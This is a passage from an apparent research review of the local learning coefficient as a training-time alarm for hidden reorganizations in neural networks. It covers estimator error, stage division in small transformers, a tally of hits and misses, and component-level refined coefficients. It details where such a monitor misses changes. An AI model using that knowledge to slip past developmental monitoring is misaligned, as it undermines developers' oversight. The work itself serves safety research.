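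Cai then trained five small networks to classify handwritten digits and compared several versions of the estimate. Three versions differ only in the loss they subtract from the chain's average. The first subtracts the checkpoint's own loss, as in the standard estimator. The second subtracts the lowest loss along the chain, and the third subtracts the lowest loss along a chain at the final checkpoint. The last column gives results from a different method.

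| Epoch (pass through the data) | Checkpoint's own loss | Lowest loss on the chain | Lowest loss at the final checkpoint | Variance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 228 |

Over the first eight epochs, the standard estimate was negative but rose from each checkpoint to the next. The other two subtraction methods gave falling values from the same chains, so the choice of reference loss affected whether the estimate rose or fell.

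The variance method avoids this choice by measuring how much the loss varies along the chain. At a minimum of the loss, $(n\beta)^2$ times this variance also approaches the LLC under suitable conditions. Random differences between batches inflate the variance, so Cai evaluates several batches at each point and subtracts the variance these differences add, which was 77.5 percent of the total at epoch 40. The corrected curve fell and then rose again, while the uncorrected one kept falling. But a slope raises the variance estimate by exactly as much as it lowers the standard one, and Cai presents the result as a training diagnostic, not as the LLC. The evidence comes from one type of small network.

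### Tests against known coefficients

Deep linear networks offer the best check on the estimator because mathematicians can calculate their LLC exactly. These networks multiply the input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear units in between. The whole network computes the same function as a single matrix, but many combinations of layers produce that matrix, so the landscape is highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues tested hundreds of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the theoretical values.

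The theoretical value in that comparison was the lowest LLC among all perfect solutions, and the solution they tested could have had a higher one. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) avoided this problem by constructing solutions whose own LLC is known. They compared five samplers, using networks of up to 100 million parameters for the most degenerate solutions but only about 10,000 for arbitrary ones, because their exact LLC is much harder to calculate.

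In this test, plain SGLD was accurate on average at the most degenerate solutions only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs diverged. A variant with RMSProp preconditioning, which adapts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also failed more visibly, whereas plain SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but wrong values without any obvious warning. When Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLC of individual attention heads in a four-layer language model, the variant gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not.

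The errors also depended on the kind of solution. In the smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at arbitrary solutions but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, while the RMSProp variant overestimated it at arbitrary solutions. Part of a change in an LLC curve could therefore come from the sampler's bias changing as the network moves into a more degenerate region.

LLC estimates have errors in simple examples too. Cai calculates that for the loss $w^2$, whose LLC is 0.5, a moderate step size gives an estimate of 0.526, and doubling it gives 0.556. For $w_1^2w_2^2$, which has the same LLC, even perfect sampling at an $n\beta$ of 10,000 gives only 0.43 in Cai's setup, because the effect of the logarithmic factor in the volume law shrinks slowly as $n\beta$ grows.

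Deep linear networks do not contain every kind of degeneracy, and the tests on them used quite different settings from those used for the language model. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran chains of 50,000 steps from exact minima, with $n\beta$ around 72,400 and $\gamma$ at 1. Their results show that SGLD-type samplers can recover the LLC under good conditions, but do not validate 200-step chains run in mid-training with an $n\beta$ of 21.7. Theory cannot yet provide that validation, because the standard proofs that SGLD converges assume that gradients do not grow too quickly, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate this assumption.

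### The shape of the curve and its absolute value

The absolute value of an estimate means little without the settings that produced it. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of one trained model many times and found that the estimate had a log-linear relationship with $\gamma$ at each of several step sizes. Lau and colleagues did not know the true LLC of ResNet18, so they kept the sampler settings fixed and interpreted the estimates only relative to one another.

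Ranking two solutions by their coefficients is easier than estimating the values accurately. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often a sampler put two solutions in the correct order, and for the RMSProp variant the order became reliable at smaller step sizes than the values did. Recent work accordingly looks for one group of settings that suits a whole training run. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrowed down its settings on deep linear networks with known coefficients. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampler for a related quantity, tried combinations of $s$, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ until one worked at every selected checkpoint, then inspected the loss traces at all the other checkpoints. It leaves open how best to tune these settings.

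A rise or fall in the curve is credible if it is larger than the variation between seeds and appears with other reasonable values of $\gamma$ and the step size. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 4.2 over training. The largest change they identified was a rise of 149, far above that average, but the last was a rise of 3.6, which is below it. Early in training, when the slope is steep, even a large and repeatable change may reflect the gradient more than the degeneracy.

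## Dividing a training run into stages

As a network trains, its estimated LLC rises, falls and levels off, and these plateaus can serve as boundaries between developmental stages. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues proposed this method in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), the first version of their study of loss landscape degeneracy. They tried it on their small language model and their regression transformer.

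### The plateau procedure

The procedure borrows from the Bayesian picture, in which the LLC would be constant while a learner stayed at one solution and change when it jumped to another. Hoogland and colleagues look for the constant parts in four steps:

1. They estimate the LLC at many checkpoints. They saved the language model every 10 steps and used one checkpoint per 100 steps for most analyses. For the regression model they saved 190 checkpoints, 100 of them evenly spaced and 90 spaced logarithmically.
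2. They fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that finds a smooth function close to noisy points without assuming a particular formula.
3. They calculate the curve's slope against the logarithm of the step number.
4. They mark a boundary wherever this slope is zero or nearly zero.

The logarithm compensates for the LLC's tendency to change more slowly as training goes on. The slope against log time equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so a rise of 1 per 1,000 steps counts as a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000.

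The slope passes through zero at a peak or a trough, so the boundary is easy to find. But the LLC can also rise, slow down and rise again without becoming completely flat. To handle these cases, the researchers treat slopes below a set tolerance as zero. They also require the slope at a boundary to be closer to zero than at neighboring points, because otherwise one long flat stretch would produce several boundaries.

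Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of log time and the tolerance. Once these choices are made, the division needs no further human judgment. The procedure gave four boundaries in each of the two models. Four of these eight boundaries lie between two rises or between two falls. Boundaries of this kind can depend on the tolerance, so a stricter setting might merge the stages on either side.

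Theory gives little assurance that plateaus mark anything in a real training run, because checkpoints are usually not at minima. *Stagewise development in neural networks*, a post that accompanied the first version, calls this use of the LLC "a slight sleight of hand". Its working hypothesis is that at a boundary the model has reached a critical point, where the gradient is zero, for some subset of the data. The case for the method is therefore empirical and depends on whether other measurements also change at the boundaries.

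### Five stages in a language model

The language model has two layers, each with eight attention heads. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They label the stages of its training LM1 to LM5.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
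| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | None |

During LM1 the model learned how often each token follows another in bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent tokens. Predicting from these frequencies is the best strategy for a model that considers only the current token. The vocabulary had 5,000 tokens, so many words were split into pieces, and much of the improvement came from finishing words, such as adding "ire" to "des". The model's predictions were closest to the true bigram frequencies at the end of the stage, when their cross-entropy with those frequencies was only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value.

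In LM2 the model began to use the positions of tokens. Setting the parameters that encode position to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but clearly worsened it afterwards. The model also became much better at predicting common n-grams (runs of n tokens) of length three and four, such as the tokens that make up "Linux" and "Supreme".

The induction circuit formed during the next two stages, LM3 and LM4. This circuit is the combination of heads that continues repeated patterns. Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the preceding token during both stages. In LM4, two second-layer heads took on the attention pattern of induction heads, and the model became better at using context.

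The small fall in the LLC during LM3 has no settled explanation. The team's post calls it mysterious, and the published paper suggests that it may be related to interaction between heads. A more specific possible explanation comes from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), which found evidence that around the end of LM3 some first-layer heads start to forget simple token patterns and take on a supporting role for second-layer heads.

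LM5 covers two-thirds of the run, and the loss fell almost as much during it as during LM4. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in this stage, but they do not claim that their list is complete. They also note that LM5 might divide further, but the LLC estimates are too noisy late in training for them to draw a conclusion.

### Five stages in a regression model

The regression model has 51,717 parameters and learns a task with a known best solution. Each training sequence contains eight examples of a linear rule. An input is a list of four random numbers, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. Every sequence has its own weights, so the model has to infer them from the earlier examples in the sequence. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model for 500,000 steps, with 256 new sequences at each step.

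| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context regression |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse results on large inputs; many normalization weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
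| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | None |

The weights average zero across sequences, so a model that ignores the examples does best by always guessing zero. This strategy has an average squared error of 4.125, because each of the four products contributes 1 on average and the noise adds 0.125. The model came close to this strategy at the end of LR1, much as the language model first learned the best prediction from the current token alone.

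During LR2 the model learned to infer the weights from the examples. It first got better at using the early examples in a sequence, while temporarily getting worse at predictions late in the sequence. The benefit from the later examples stopped growing at around step 23,000, while the benefit from the early ones kept growing for the rest of the run. The plateau procedure treats these changes as one stage because the LLC was rising throughout. A stage can therefore contain several distinct developments, which an alarm based on stage boundaries would not separate.

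### A deterioration that the loss did not reveal

In LR3 and LR4 the loss continued to fall slightly, so the model was still improving on typical sequences, but it was getting worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues tested this by drawing inputs from wider distributions than the training distribution. After an early decline, performance on moderately large inputs recovered between steps 4,000 and 23,000. Between steps 75,000 and 130,000, performance deteriorated on inputs with a scale parameter above about 3 (the training value was 1).

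The training loss could not reveal this because large inputs are rare. An input at least three times the typical length has a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so only about 300 of the run's roughly one billion inputs would have been that long.

Over the same two stages, part of the network collapsed. A layer normalization rescales the network's internal activations, then multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. In the last layer normalization, a large fraction of the weights shrank to zero, as did many of the weights in the output layer after it. The model's predictions came to depend on a handful of its 64 internal dimensions. In LR4 the shrinkage spread to earlier layers, especially the normalization before the first attention layer. The researchers used no weight decay or other explicit penalty that would push weights toward zero.

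This collapse could explain part of the fall in the LLC. If a normalization weight and its bias are both zero, the next layer receives a zero from that dimension, so the parameter that multiplies it can take any value without affecting the output. If each ordinary parameter that becomes unused lowers the LLC by 1/2, the fall of 44.1 in LR4 would correspond to about 88 parameters. Hoogland and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture. It requires the weights to be exactly zero, but real weights only come close, and other changes may have contributed to the fall.

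Of the ten stages, LR3 and LR4 come closest to what an alarm is meant to detect, because the model got worse in a way that did not show in its training loss. The LLC began to fall at step 40,000, about 35,000 steps before performance on large inputs began to deteriorate. That lead time would be useful if a developer could recognize the peak promptly. However, the researchers located the peak by fitting a curve to the whole run, and detecting one during training is harder.

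The fall would also have been hard to interpret. The model got worse on large inputs but kept improving on sequences with unusually large weights, so the falling LLC did not signal a general loss of robustness. The size of the fall was also a poor guide to the damage. Almost all of the deterioration between steps 75,000 and 130,000 happened in LR3, when the LLC fell by 12.3, rather than in LR4, when it fell by 44.1. The falling LLC would have given a developer a reason to investigate but no indication of which inputs to test, and a developer who had already thought to test large inputs would have found the problem without it.

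This was also a loss of competence on rare inputs, not a value-relevant change, because a regression model does not pursue or avoid anything. Still, the case shows that a network can become simpler and improve on its training distribution while becoming less reliable elsewhere. In this respect it resembles the simple shortcuts that worry Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues.

### Interpreting stages after the fact

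Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then searched for changes in behavior and structure that matched them. This order makes the matches less impressive, because a researcher who tracks enough measurements will find some that change near any given boundary. If 20 measurements each change once, at a random point in log time between steps 100 and 50,000, the chance that at least one changes within 20 percent of a particular boundary is about 74 percent.

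The actual matches are better than this example suggests. Olsson and colleagues had already established the importance of induction heads and the score for learning from context, so neither was invented to fit the LLC curve. The bigram result is also quite specific, since the model's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies at the boundary and then moved away.

A one-layer version of the language model is a more independent test. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, its predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies, it began to benefit from positional information, and it suddenly started to improve on common n-grams. The LLC curve also had a boundary there, but it was the second boundary in the one-layer run. The researchers have no explanation for the stage before it, from step 400 to step 900, when the LLC fell in the one-layer model but rose in the two-layer model. Part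 of this difference could come from the estimator, which used a stronger pull toward the checkpoint for the one-layer model. If the estimator doesn't explain the difference, the same development can follow either a rise or a fall in the LLC, and the direction of the curve reveals little about what a model is learning.

Searching after the fact can also miss structure. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found a structure in the same two-layer model that the original analysis had missed. They measured how each head's local loss geometry responds to individual tokens in context, then plotted the tokens so that those with similar responses were close together. Spaces that follow other spaces formed a separate cluster, ordered by how many spaces came before. The model had apparently learned to count spaces, possibly using many heads, but Wang and colleagues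 cannot yet explain how.

The response to spaces began to change at around step 1,000, close to the first boundary, and the cluster was separate by step 9,000. It was still changing shape between step 17,500 and the end of training, a stage for which Hoogland and colleagues had reported nothing. The space-counting structure shows that an empty entry for a stage may only mean that nobody has looked for the right thing. It doesn't show that the boundaries were wrong, but it does show that several developments can share one. Around step 900 the model finished learning bigrams and started using position, and soon afterwards it started to treat spaces differently. We cannot tell from the LLC curve alone which of these changes, if any, produced the plateau.

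### Boundaries and the start of a change

Hoogland and colleagues interpret a boundary as the point when some structure has finished forming. This seriously limits the use of boundaries as alarms, because developers would want to know when a structure starts to form.

The induction circuit, for example, began to form a full stage before the stages credited with building it. In this circuit, a second-layer head reads from the part of the network's internal state to which a first-layer head writes. Hoogland and colleagues measured this connection from the parameters and found that the future induction heads began to connect to first-layer heads near the start of LM2, soon after step 900. The attention patterns that identify the circuit developed mostly in LM3 and LM4, and the boundary that marks its completion is at step 17,000. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, the heads' response to repeated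 patterns began to grow slowly at around step 2,000 and rapidly at some point before step 10,000, which also suggests a gradual start.

The connections began to form close to the boundary at step 900, but nobody could have inferred from that plateau that an induction circuit would form. The researchers knew which connections to examine because they had already identified the relevant heads later in training. Tracing heads backwards from the finished model could also miss some that were in the circuit at first. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, searched for induction heads separately at each checkpoint of three language models with about a billion parameters or more. The heads in the circuit when it first formed overlapped with those in the final circuit by only about a third, because some strong early heads faded and others joined late.

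*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, distinguishes understanding how behaviors develop from forecasting or controlling what a model will do later. It puts developmental interpretability in the first category. The plateau procedure fits this description well because it divides a run into stages after the run has finished.

### Repeat runs and the question of cause

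Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the data. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, including the unexplained fall in LM3. In three of them, the procedure split LM5 into two additional stages. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5, with very little variation. The main stages are therefore reproducible, although the divisions late in language-model training are less reliable.

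These repeats used the same architecture, data and training settings, and the researchers don't claim that other transformers develop in the same way. They suspect that the small vocabulary made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because each bigram would be less frequent with a larger vocabulary. Among other signals from the same runs, trajectory principal components support some of the boundaries in both models, while the Hessian reveals only one of the four in the regression model.

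Hoogland and colleagues once titled their study *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, but in the version published in 2025 they replaced "Drives" with "and". In that version, they describe their results as suggestive evidence of a link between degeneracy and development, and leave the question of causation to future work. Showing that degeneracy drives development would require changing only the degeneracy and finding that the structure developed differently.

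The LLC could serve as an alarm whether degeneracy causes new structure, new structure changes the landscape, or something else causes both, provided that it responds reliably to reorganizations. To measure that reliability, researchers would have to start from a list of known reorganizations and count how many coincide with a change in the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues started from the curve and looked for reorganizations, so their results cannot provide a miss rate.

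## Hits and misses in other small models

Some networks are so small, or have such simple tasks, that researchers can see a reorganization without consulting the LLC. These networks allow a rough count of hits and misses, which the language and regression runs of Hoogland and colleagues could not provide. A hit here means only that the LLC marked a known reorganization, because none of these networks has anything like a goal.

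### Changes of encoding in a toy model

The toy model of superposition represents six features as arrows in a plane. It has only 18 parameters, and plotting the arrows shows how it encodes the features. Chen and colleagues also identified 18 families of solutions and their losses, so the height of a plateau in the loss curve indicated which solution a run had reached.

One set of runs started the network near a square arrangement of arrows and trained it on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs. Each time the network moved from one known solution to another, the loss dropped and the estimated LLC rose. Across 400 networks trained from more varied starting points, the solutions with lower loss again had higher LLC estimates. The estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative but still in the right order.

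The LLC marked these changes, but the loss curve did too, so a developer would have learned little from the extra computation.

The exact coefficients also show that the size of a jump in the LLC is a poor guide to its importance. The pentagon solution outputs zero for the feature it leaves out. Always outputting that feature's average value, 1/12, works slightly better and raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5, the same as the hexagon's. A network that moved from this improved pentagon to the hexagon would therefore change its encoding without changing its LLC. Chen and colleagues did not observe this move in training, but even a perfect estimate of the LLC would not reveal it.

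### Attention heads that divide the work

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer transformers to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. To produce the next number in the sorted list, an attention head has to find the smallest number above the current one and copy it. Both operations leave visible patterns in the head's matrices, and these patterns provide evidence independent of the LLC.

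The standard network had two heads and learned to sort within a few hundred steps. At first, the heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. They then divided the numbers between them, and as they did, the LLC fell and the loss fell slightly. Both the division and the fall in the LLC still occurred when Urdshals and Urdshals removed weight decay, which might otherwise have forced the network to simplify.

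This result is harder to interpret because the LLC also fell slightly in a network with only one head, around the time that stripes appeared in its copying pattern. That network has no second head to split the task with, so part of the fall in the two-head network may come from a general cleanup of the matrices.

Urdshals and Urdshals also trained a two-head network on lists whose neighboring numbers were 2.2 apart on average instead of 4.7. The heads divided the numbers as before, but then one head's share shrank until that head switched to suppressing the numbers that the other copied. The LLC fell while the share was shrinking and reached its minimum at the switch. Over the same period, the network got worse at sorting lists with ordinary gaps. As in the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, performance on inputs unlike the training data worsened as the LLC fell.

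Other variants produced clear misses:

- **Three heads.** At around step 5,900, the third head switched to suppression. The loss on lists with small gaps fell, but neither the LLC nor the ordinary loss registered the switch.
- **A larger vocabulary.** With about four times as many numbers, one head eventually extended its copying to the whole range. Urdshals and Urdshals consider this a qualitatively different solution. The loss dropped slightly and the LLC did not.
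- **Noisy lists.** When some neighboring numbers in the sorted lists were in the wrong order, the heads settled into opposite roles, one copying and one apparently suppressing. The LLC never dropped.

In a four-head network, by contrast, the LLC dropped slightly when one head took over most of the sorting late in training.

Urdshals and Urdshals report that the LLC fell every time heads divided the numbers. The misses involve other kinds of change, so they don't contradict this, but a developer would not know in advance which kind to expect. Some of the misses may also come from the estimator, since the landscape could have changed without the estimate reflecting it. For the larger vocabulary, the sampler's step size was 33 times that for the standard network, and its chains were one-fifteenth as long.

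### A general solution that fades

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies the case closest to an alarm's intended use. Its networks, two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples, much like the earlier regression model. But each sequence used one rule from a fixed set, so two strategies worked well. A network could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule, or memorize the set and work out which rule applied. Memorizing gives a lower training loss but fails on new rules.

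Carroll and colleagues trained networks on sets of 1 to 32,768 rules, and one network on an unlimited supply, for 150,000 steps each. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks approached the general strategy and then switched to the memorized one. Their loss on new rules fell, then began to rise at about step 2,600 with 16 rules and about step 14,700 with 128. Networks with 362 or more rules kept the general strategy to the end.

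A developer watching only the training loss would see continued improvement while the network lost its ability to handle new rules. The LLC gave a partial warning, spiking close to the turning point for some of the smaller sets in the affected range but only weakly or not at all for the larger ones.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that another change may have hidden the switch's effect on the LLC. The LLC of every network declined later in training, possibly because of the same collapse of weights that Hoogland and colleagues had found. With larger sets, the switch happened close to or during this decline, which could have cancelled out any rise that the switch caused.

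Their stronger evidence comes from comparing finished networks. The LLC of the memorized solution grew with the number of rules and overtook that of the general solution at about the set size where the detour began. This fits the free energy account, but that account also predicts that every network will eventually memorize, and Carroll and colleagues have no firm explanation for why those with 362 or more rules never did. Comparing finished networks also does not show that the LLC can detect the switch within a single run.

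### Grokking

Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from memorizing to generalizing. Cullen and colleagues tested their account of it on a two-layer network with about 163,000 parameters that learned addition modulo 53 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 53). They trained it on 40 percent of the possible sums and tested whether it generalized to the rest.

After the network had memorized the training examples, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on held-out examples rose sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The LLC was computed from the training examples alone. Similar curves appeared with other moduli, network widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

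This is the best hit among the small models, because the training loss showed almost no sign of the change and the LLC peaked before generalization improved sharply. But the main curve is an average over 100 runs, so it doesn't show how reliably the peak came first in individual runs. In this task, a held-out test set also detects the change with much less compute. The LLC would be more valuable where nobody knows what to put in the test set.

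The formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive support their account less well than the measurements do. For this network, the formulas give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for a typical general one, but the account needs the general solution to have the lower LLC. The two values are not really comparable, because the first calculation treats one layer as frozen and counts only the other. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained network may be more degenerate than the typical case. Still, the formulas do not show that the LLC has to fall during grokking, so that claim depends on the measured curves.

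Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict how long grokking takes using an idea from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 and, in the 168 that grokked, compared the change in free energy with the time between memorizing and generalizing. The two were only weakly related. In 60 superposition networks, even the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to locate transitions in the loss curve. A strong relationship would still not have allowed forecasting, because calculating the change in free energy requires the LLC after grokking.

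### Two skills, one decline

In one course project, a one-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication modulo 113 together, from 16,900 problems. The experimenter varied the share of addition problems from 30 to 70 percent between runs. Separate test losses for the two operations showed that when the mix was uneven, the network grokked the more common one first. The experimenter expected to find two corresponding stages in the LLC curve.

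At every ratio, the LLC rose as the network memorized and then declined once. The decline began earlier when one operation dominated, but nothing in the curve indicated that two skills were forming.

The result is only suggestive, because training was unstable, with large spikes in the loss, and the experimenter smoothed the curves with a rolling average, which could blur two declines into one. But there is reason to expect the same problem in cleaner data. If two skills use separate parameters, their contributions to the LLC add up, and two overlapping declines can look like one long one. An alarm based on the LLC could therefore miss a harmful change that happened during a larger, harmless one.

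### A tally

The table counts each change once, although the heads also divided the numbers in several variants of the list-sorting network.

| Study | Size | Known change | Did the LLC mark it? | Did the loss already show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 18 parameters | New encodings of features | Yes, rises | Yes |
| Urdshals and Urdshals | 1 layer, 2 heads | Heads divide the numbers | Yes, a fall | Yes, slightly |
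| Same, smaller gaps | 1 layer, 2 heads | One head switches to suppression | Yes, a minimum | On lists with ordinary gaps |
| Same, three heads | 1 layer, 3 heads | Third head switches to suppression | No | Only on lists with small gaps |
| Same, four heads | 1 layer, 4 heads | One head takes over most sorting | Yes, a small fall | Not reported |
| Same, larger vocabulary | 1 layer, 2 heads | One head covers the whole range | No | Yes, slightly |
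| Same, noisy lists | 1 layer, 2 heads | Heads take opposite roles | No | No distinct sign |
| Carroll and colleagues, smaller sets | 2.65 million parameters | General strategy gives way to memorizing | Yes, a spike in some runs | Only on new rules |
| Carroll and colleagues, larger sets | 2.65 million parameters | The same | Weakly or not at all | Only on new rules |
| Cullen and colleagues | 163,000 parameters | Memorizing gives way to generalizing | Yes, a fall | Only on held-out examples |
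| Addition and multiplication | 1 layer | Two skills grokked at different times | One decline for both | Yes, in separate test losses |

The LLC marked six of the eleven changes, on a generous reading. Even if these were independent trials, that result would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 23 to 83 percent, and they are far from independent because six of the table's rows come from variants of one network. The table is good evidence that the LLC can respond to real reorganizations and that it sometimes misses them, but it can't be used to estimate a hit rate for planning an alarm.

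The direction of the signal also varied. The LLC rose when networks added features or memorized rules, and fell when heads took on different roles or a network grokked. An alarm triggered by both rises and falls would also go off for changes like the late decline in all of Carroll and colleagues' networks, which happened whether or not a network switched strategy.

Most of the evidence comes from one research community. Daniel Murfet coauthored the superposition study and, with Jesse Hoogland and others, the work on fading solutions. Hoogland also supervised the list-sorting project. Cullen and colleagues work elsewhere, as does Lakkapragada, but they use the same estimator. The community reports its failures mostly in appendices, and the two-skill result comes from a course project. Researchers seldom publish an experiment whose only finding is that a curve didn't change, so the real proportion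 of misses is probably higher than in the table.

False alarms are even harder to count, because counting them requires many runs in which nothing reorganized. Lakkapragada had 332 networks that never grokked, which would have been a useful comparison group, but computed the LLC only for networks that grokked.

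## Finding which part of the network changed

A change in the whole-network LLC indicates that something in the network has changed, but a developer still has to search the whole network to find out what. The estimate pools every parameter and every kind of training data, so opposite changes in two attention heads can cancel out. In their study of attention heads, Wang and colleagues addressed these problems by restricting the measurement to one component or one kind of data.

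### Refined coefficients

The weight-refined LLC covers a single component, such as an attention head. The sampler changes only that component's parameters and keeps all the others at their checkpoint values. The data-refined LLC lets every parameter vary but uses the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code, both to guide the sampler and to measure the rise in loss. Researchers can also apply both restrictions at once. Let $V_C(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings of component $C$, close to its checkpoint setting, that raise the loss on the chosen data by at most $\epsilon$. The refined LLC is then

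$$\lambda_C = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\,\log_2\frac{V_C(\epsilon)}{V_C(\epsilon/2)}.$$

As before, this is the number of extra bits it takes to halve the tolerance, but now for the component alone.

The refined LLCs of a network's components need not add up to the LLC of the whole network. Take the two-weight network with loss $a^2b^2$, whose LLC at the origin is 1/2. If $b$ stays at zero, the loss is zero for every $a$, so the refined LLC of $a$ is 0, and so is that of $b$. The loss $(a+b)^2$ also has an LLC of 1/2, but each weight has a refined LLC of 1/2, because changing one weight raises the loss unless the other changes to compensate. If the loss changed from $a^2b^2$ to $(a+b)^2$, both refined values would therefore rise from 0 to 1/2 while the total stayed the same. Conversely, if $a^2b^2$ became zero everywhere, the total would fall to 0 while both refined values stayed at 0. A developer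 who measured only single components could miss such a change in how they work together.

Data refinement worsens an old problem, which is that the sampler may drift toward lower loss when the checkpoint is not at a minimum. A checkpoint close to a minimum of the loss on the whole training mixture is usually not at a minimum of the loss on code alone. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their estimated values are accurate, but they expect their ranking of the heads to be correct.

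Each component also needs its own sampling chains. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for the whole two-layer language model, measuring its 16 heads separately would take 64,000 gradient steps per checkpoint, more than the entire training run.

### How the heads separated

Wang and colleagues followed all 16 heads of that model through training. To learn what each head did by the end, they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, and looked at the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. Besides the two previous-token heads and two induction heads already known, they found one head that attended to the current token and eleven multigram heads, which had memorized common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

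The heads' weight-refined LLC curves started out similar and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm applied to these curves sorted the heads into the same types as the ablations had. In the second layer, heads with higher LLC values had memorized more sequences, while the induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low values. This is consistent with interpreting the LLC as a description length.

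The agreement between the refined LLC and the ablations is good evidence that the refined LLC reflects what a head does, because the ablations did not use loss geometry. But the evidence comes from a few heads in one small architecture, and the researchers needed the full curves to group the heads confidently. The method identifies a head's type only after training, so it can't serve as an alarm during training.

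The two induction heads, heads 6 and 7 in the second layer, finished training with nearly identical weight-refined values, but head 6 had a clearly higher value when measured on code. The researchers therefore predicted that it specialized in the kinds of repetition common in code. Ablation supported this, because without head 6 the model did worst on repeated patterns full of punctuation and special characters.

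The curves for code also peaked several thousand steps apart, with head 7 first. When the researchers ablated one head, the rest of the model got better at using context at about the time the other head's curve peaked. The plateau procedure had placed both heads in a single stage, LM4, so in this case the refined LLC showed an order of events that the whole-network curve did not.

### A circuit found from its curves

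The same study found a structure that nobody had described in this model. Wang and colleagues suspected that the two layers would start to cooperate on complicated sequences during LM3, which would push out simpler patterns that the heads had memorized separately. To isolate the simpler patterns, they used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams.

Early in training, each head had similar refined values on this simple text and on the ordinary training data. Around LM3, the values on the simple text began to drop below those on the training data. The drop was especially large in the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because ablations suggested that they predicted multigrams throughout training. The researchers attributed the drop to these heads forgetting simple sequences and starting to pass information to the second layer.

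They checked this with nested brackets, which a model can close correctly only by keeping track of several openings. Head 5 in the second layer specialized in closing brackets. The researchers replaced only the signals it received from the first-layer multigram heads with averages. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the time they had predicted. It did some harm on simple brackets during LM4 but very little by the end of training. Changes in the parameters were consistent with this. During LM4, the second-layer multigram heads came to read more from the parts of the network's internal state that the first-layer ones write to.

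In this case, the refined LLC indicated which heads to investigate, and the other methods provided the evidence for a finding. That is enough for an alarm, which only has to direct an investigator to the right heads. However, the result depended on a well-chosen dataset, which the researchers selected because they already had a hypothesis about multigrams. A developer worried about an unfamiliar change would not know which data to use. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extends component-level measurements to much larger models.

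### Susceptibilities

One way to avoid having to choose a dataset is to test many small changes in the data at once. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this using susceptibility, a quantity from physics that measures how strongly a material responds to an outside field. Here it measures how strongly a component of the network responds to a slight shift in the data.

Suppose a fraction $h$ of the training data is replaced by data from another source. Let $\Delta L(w)$ be the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old data, and let $\phi_C(w)$ be the rise in the ordinary loss when only component $C$ moves away from the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes as the new data come in, and it equals a covariance:

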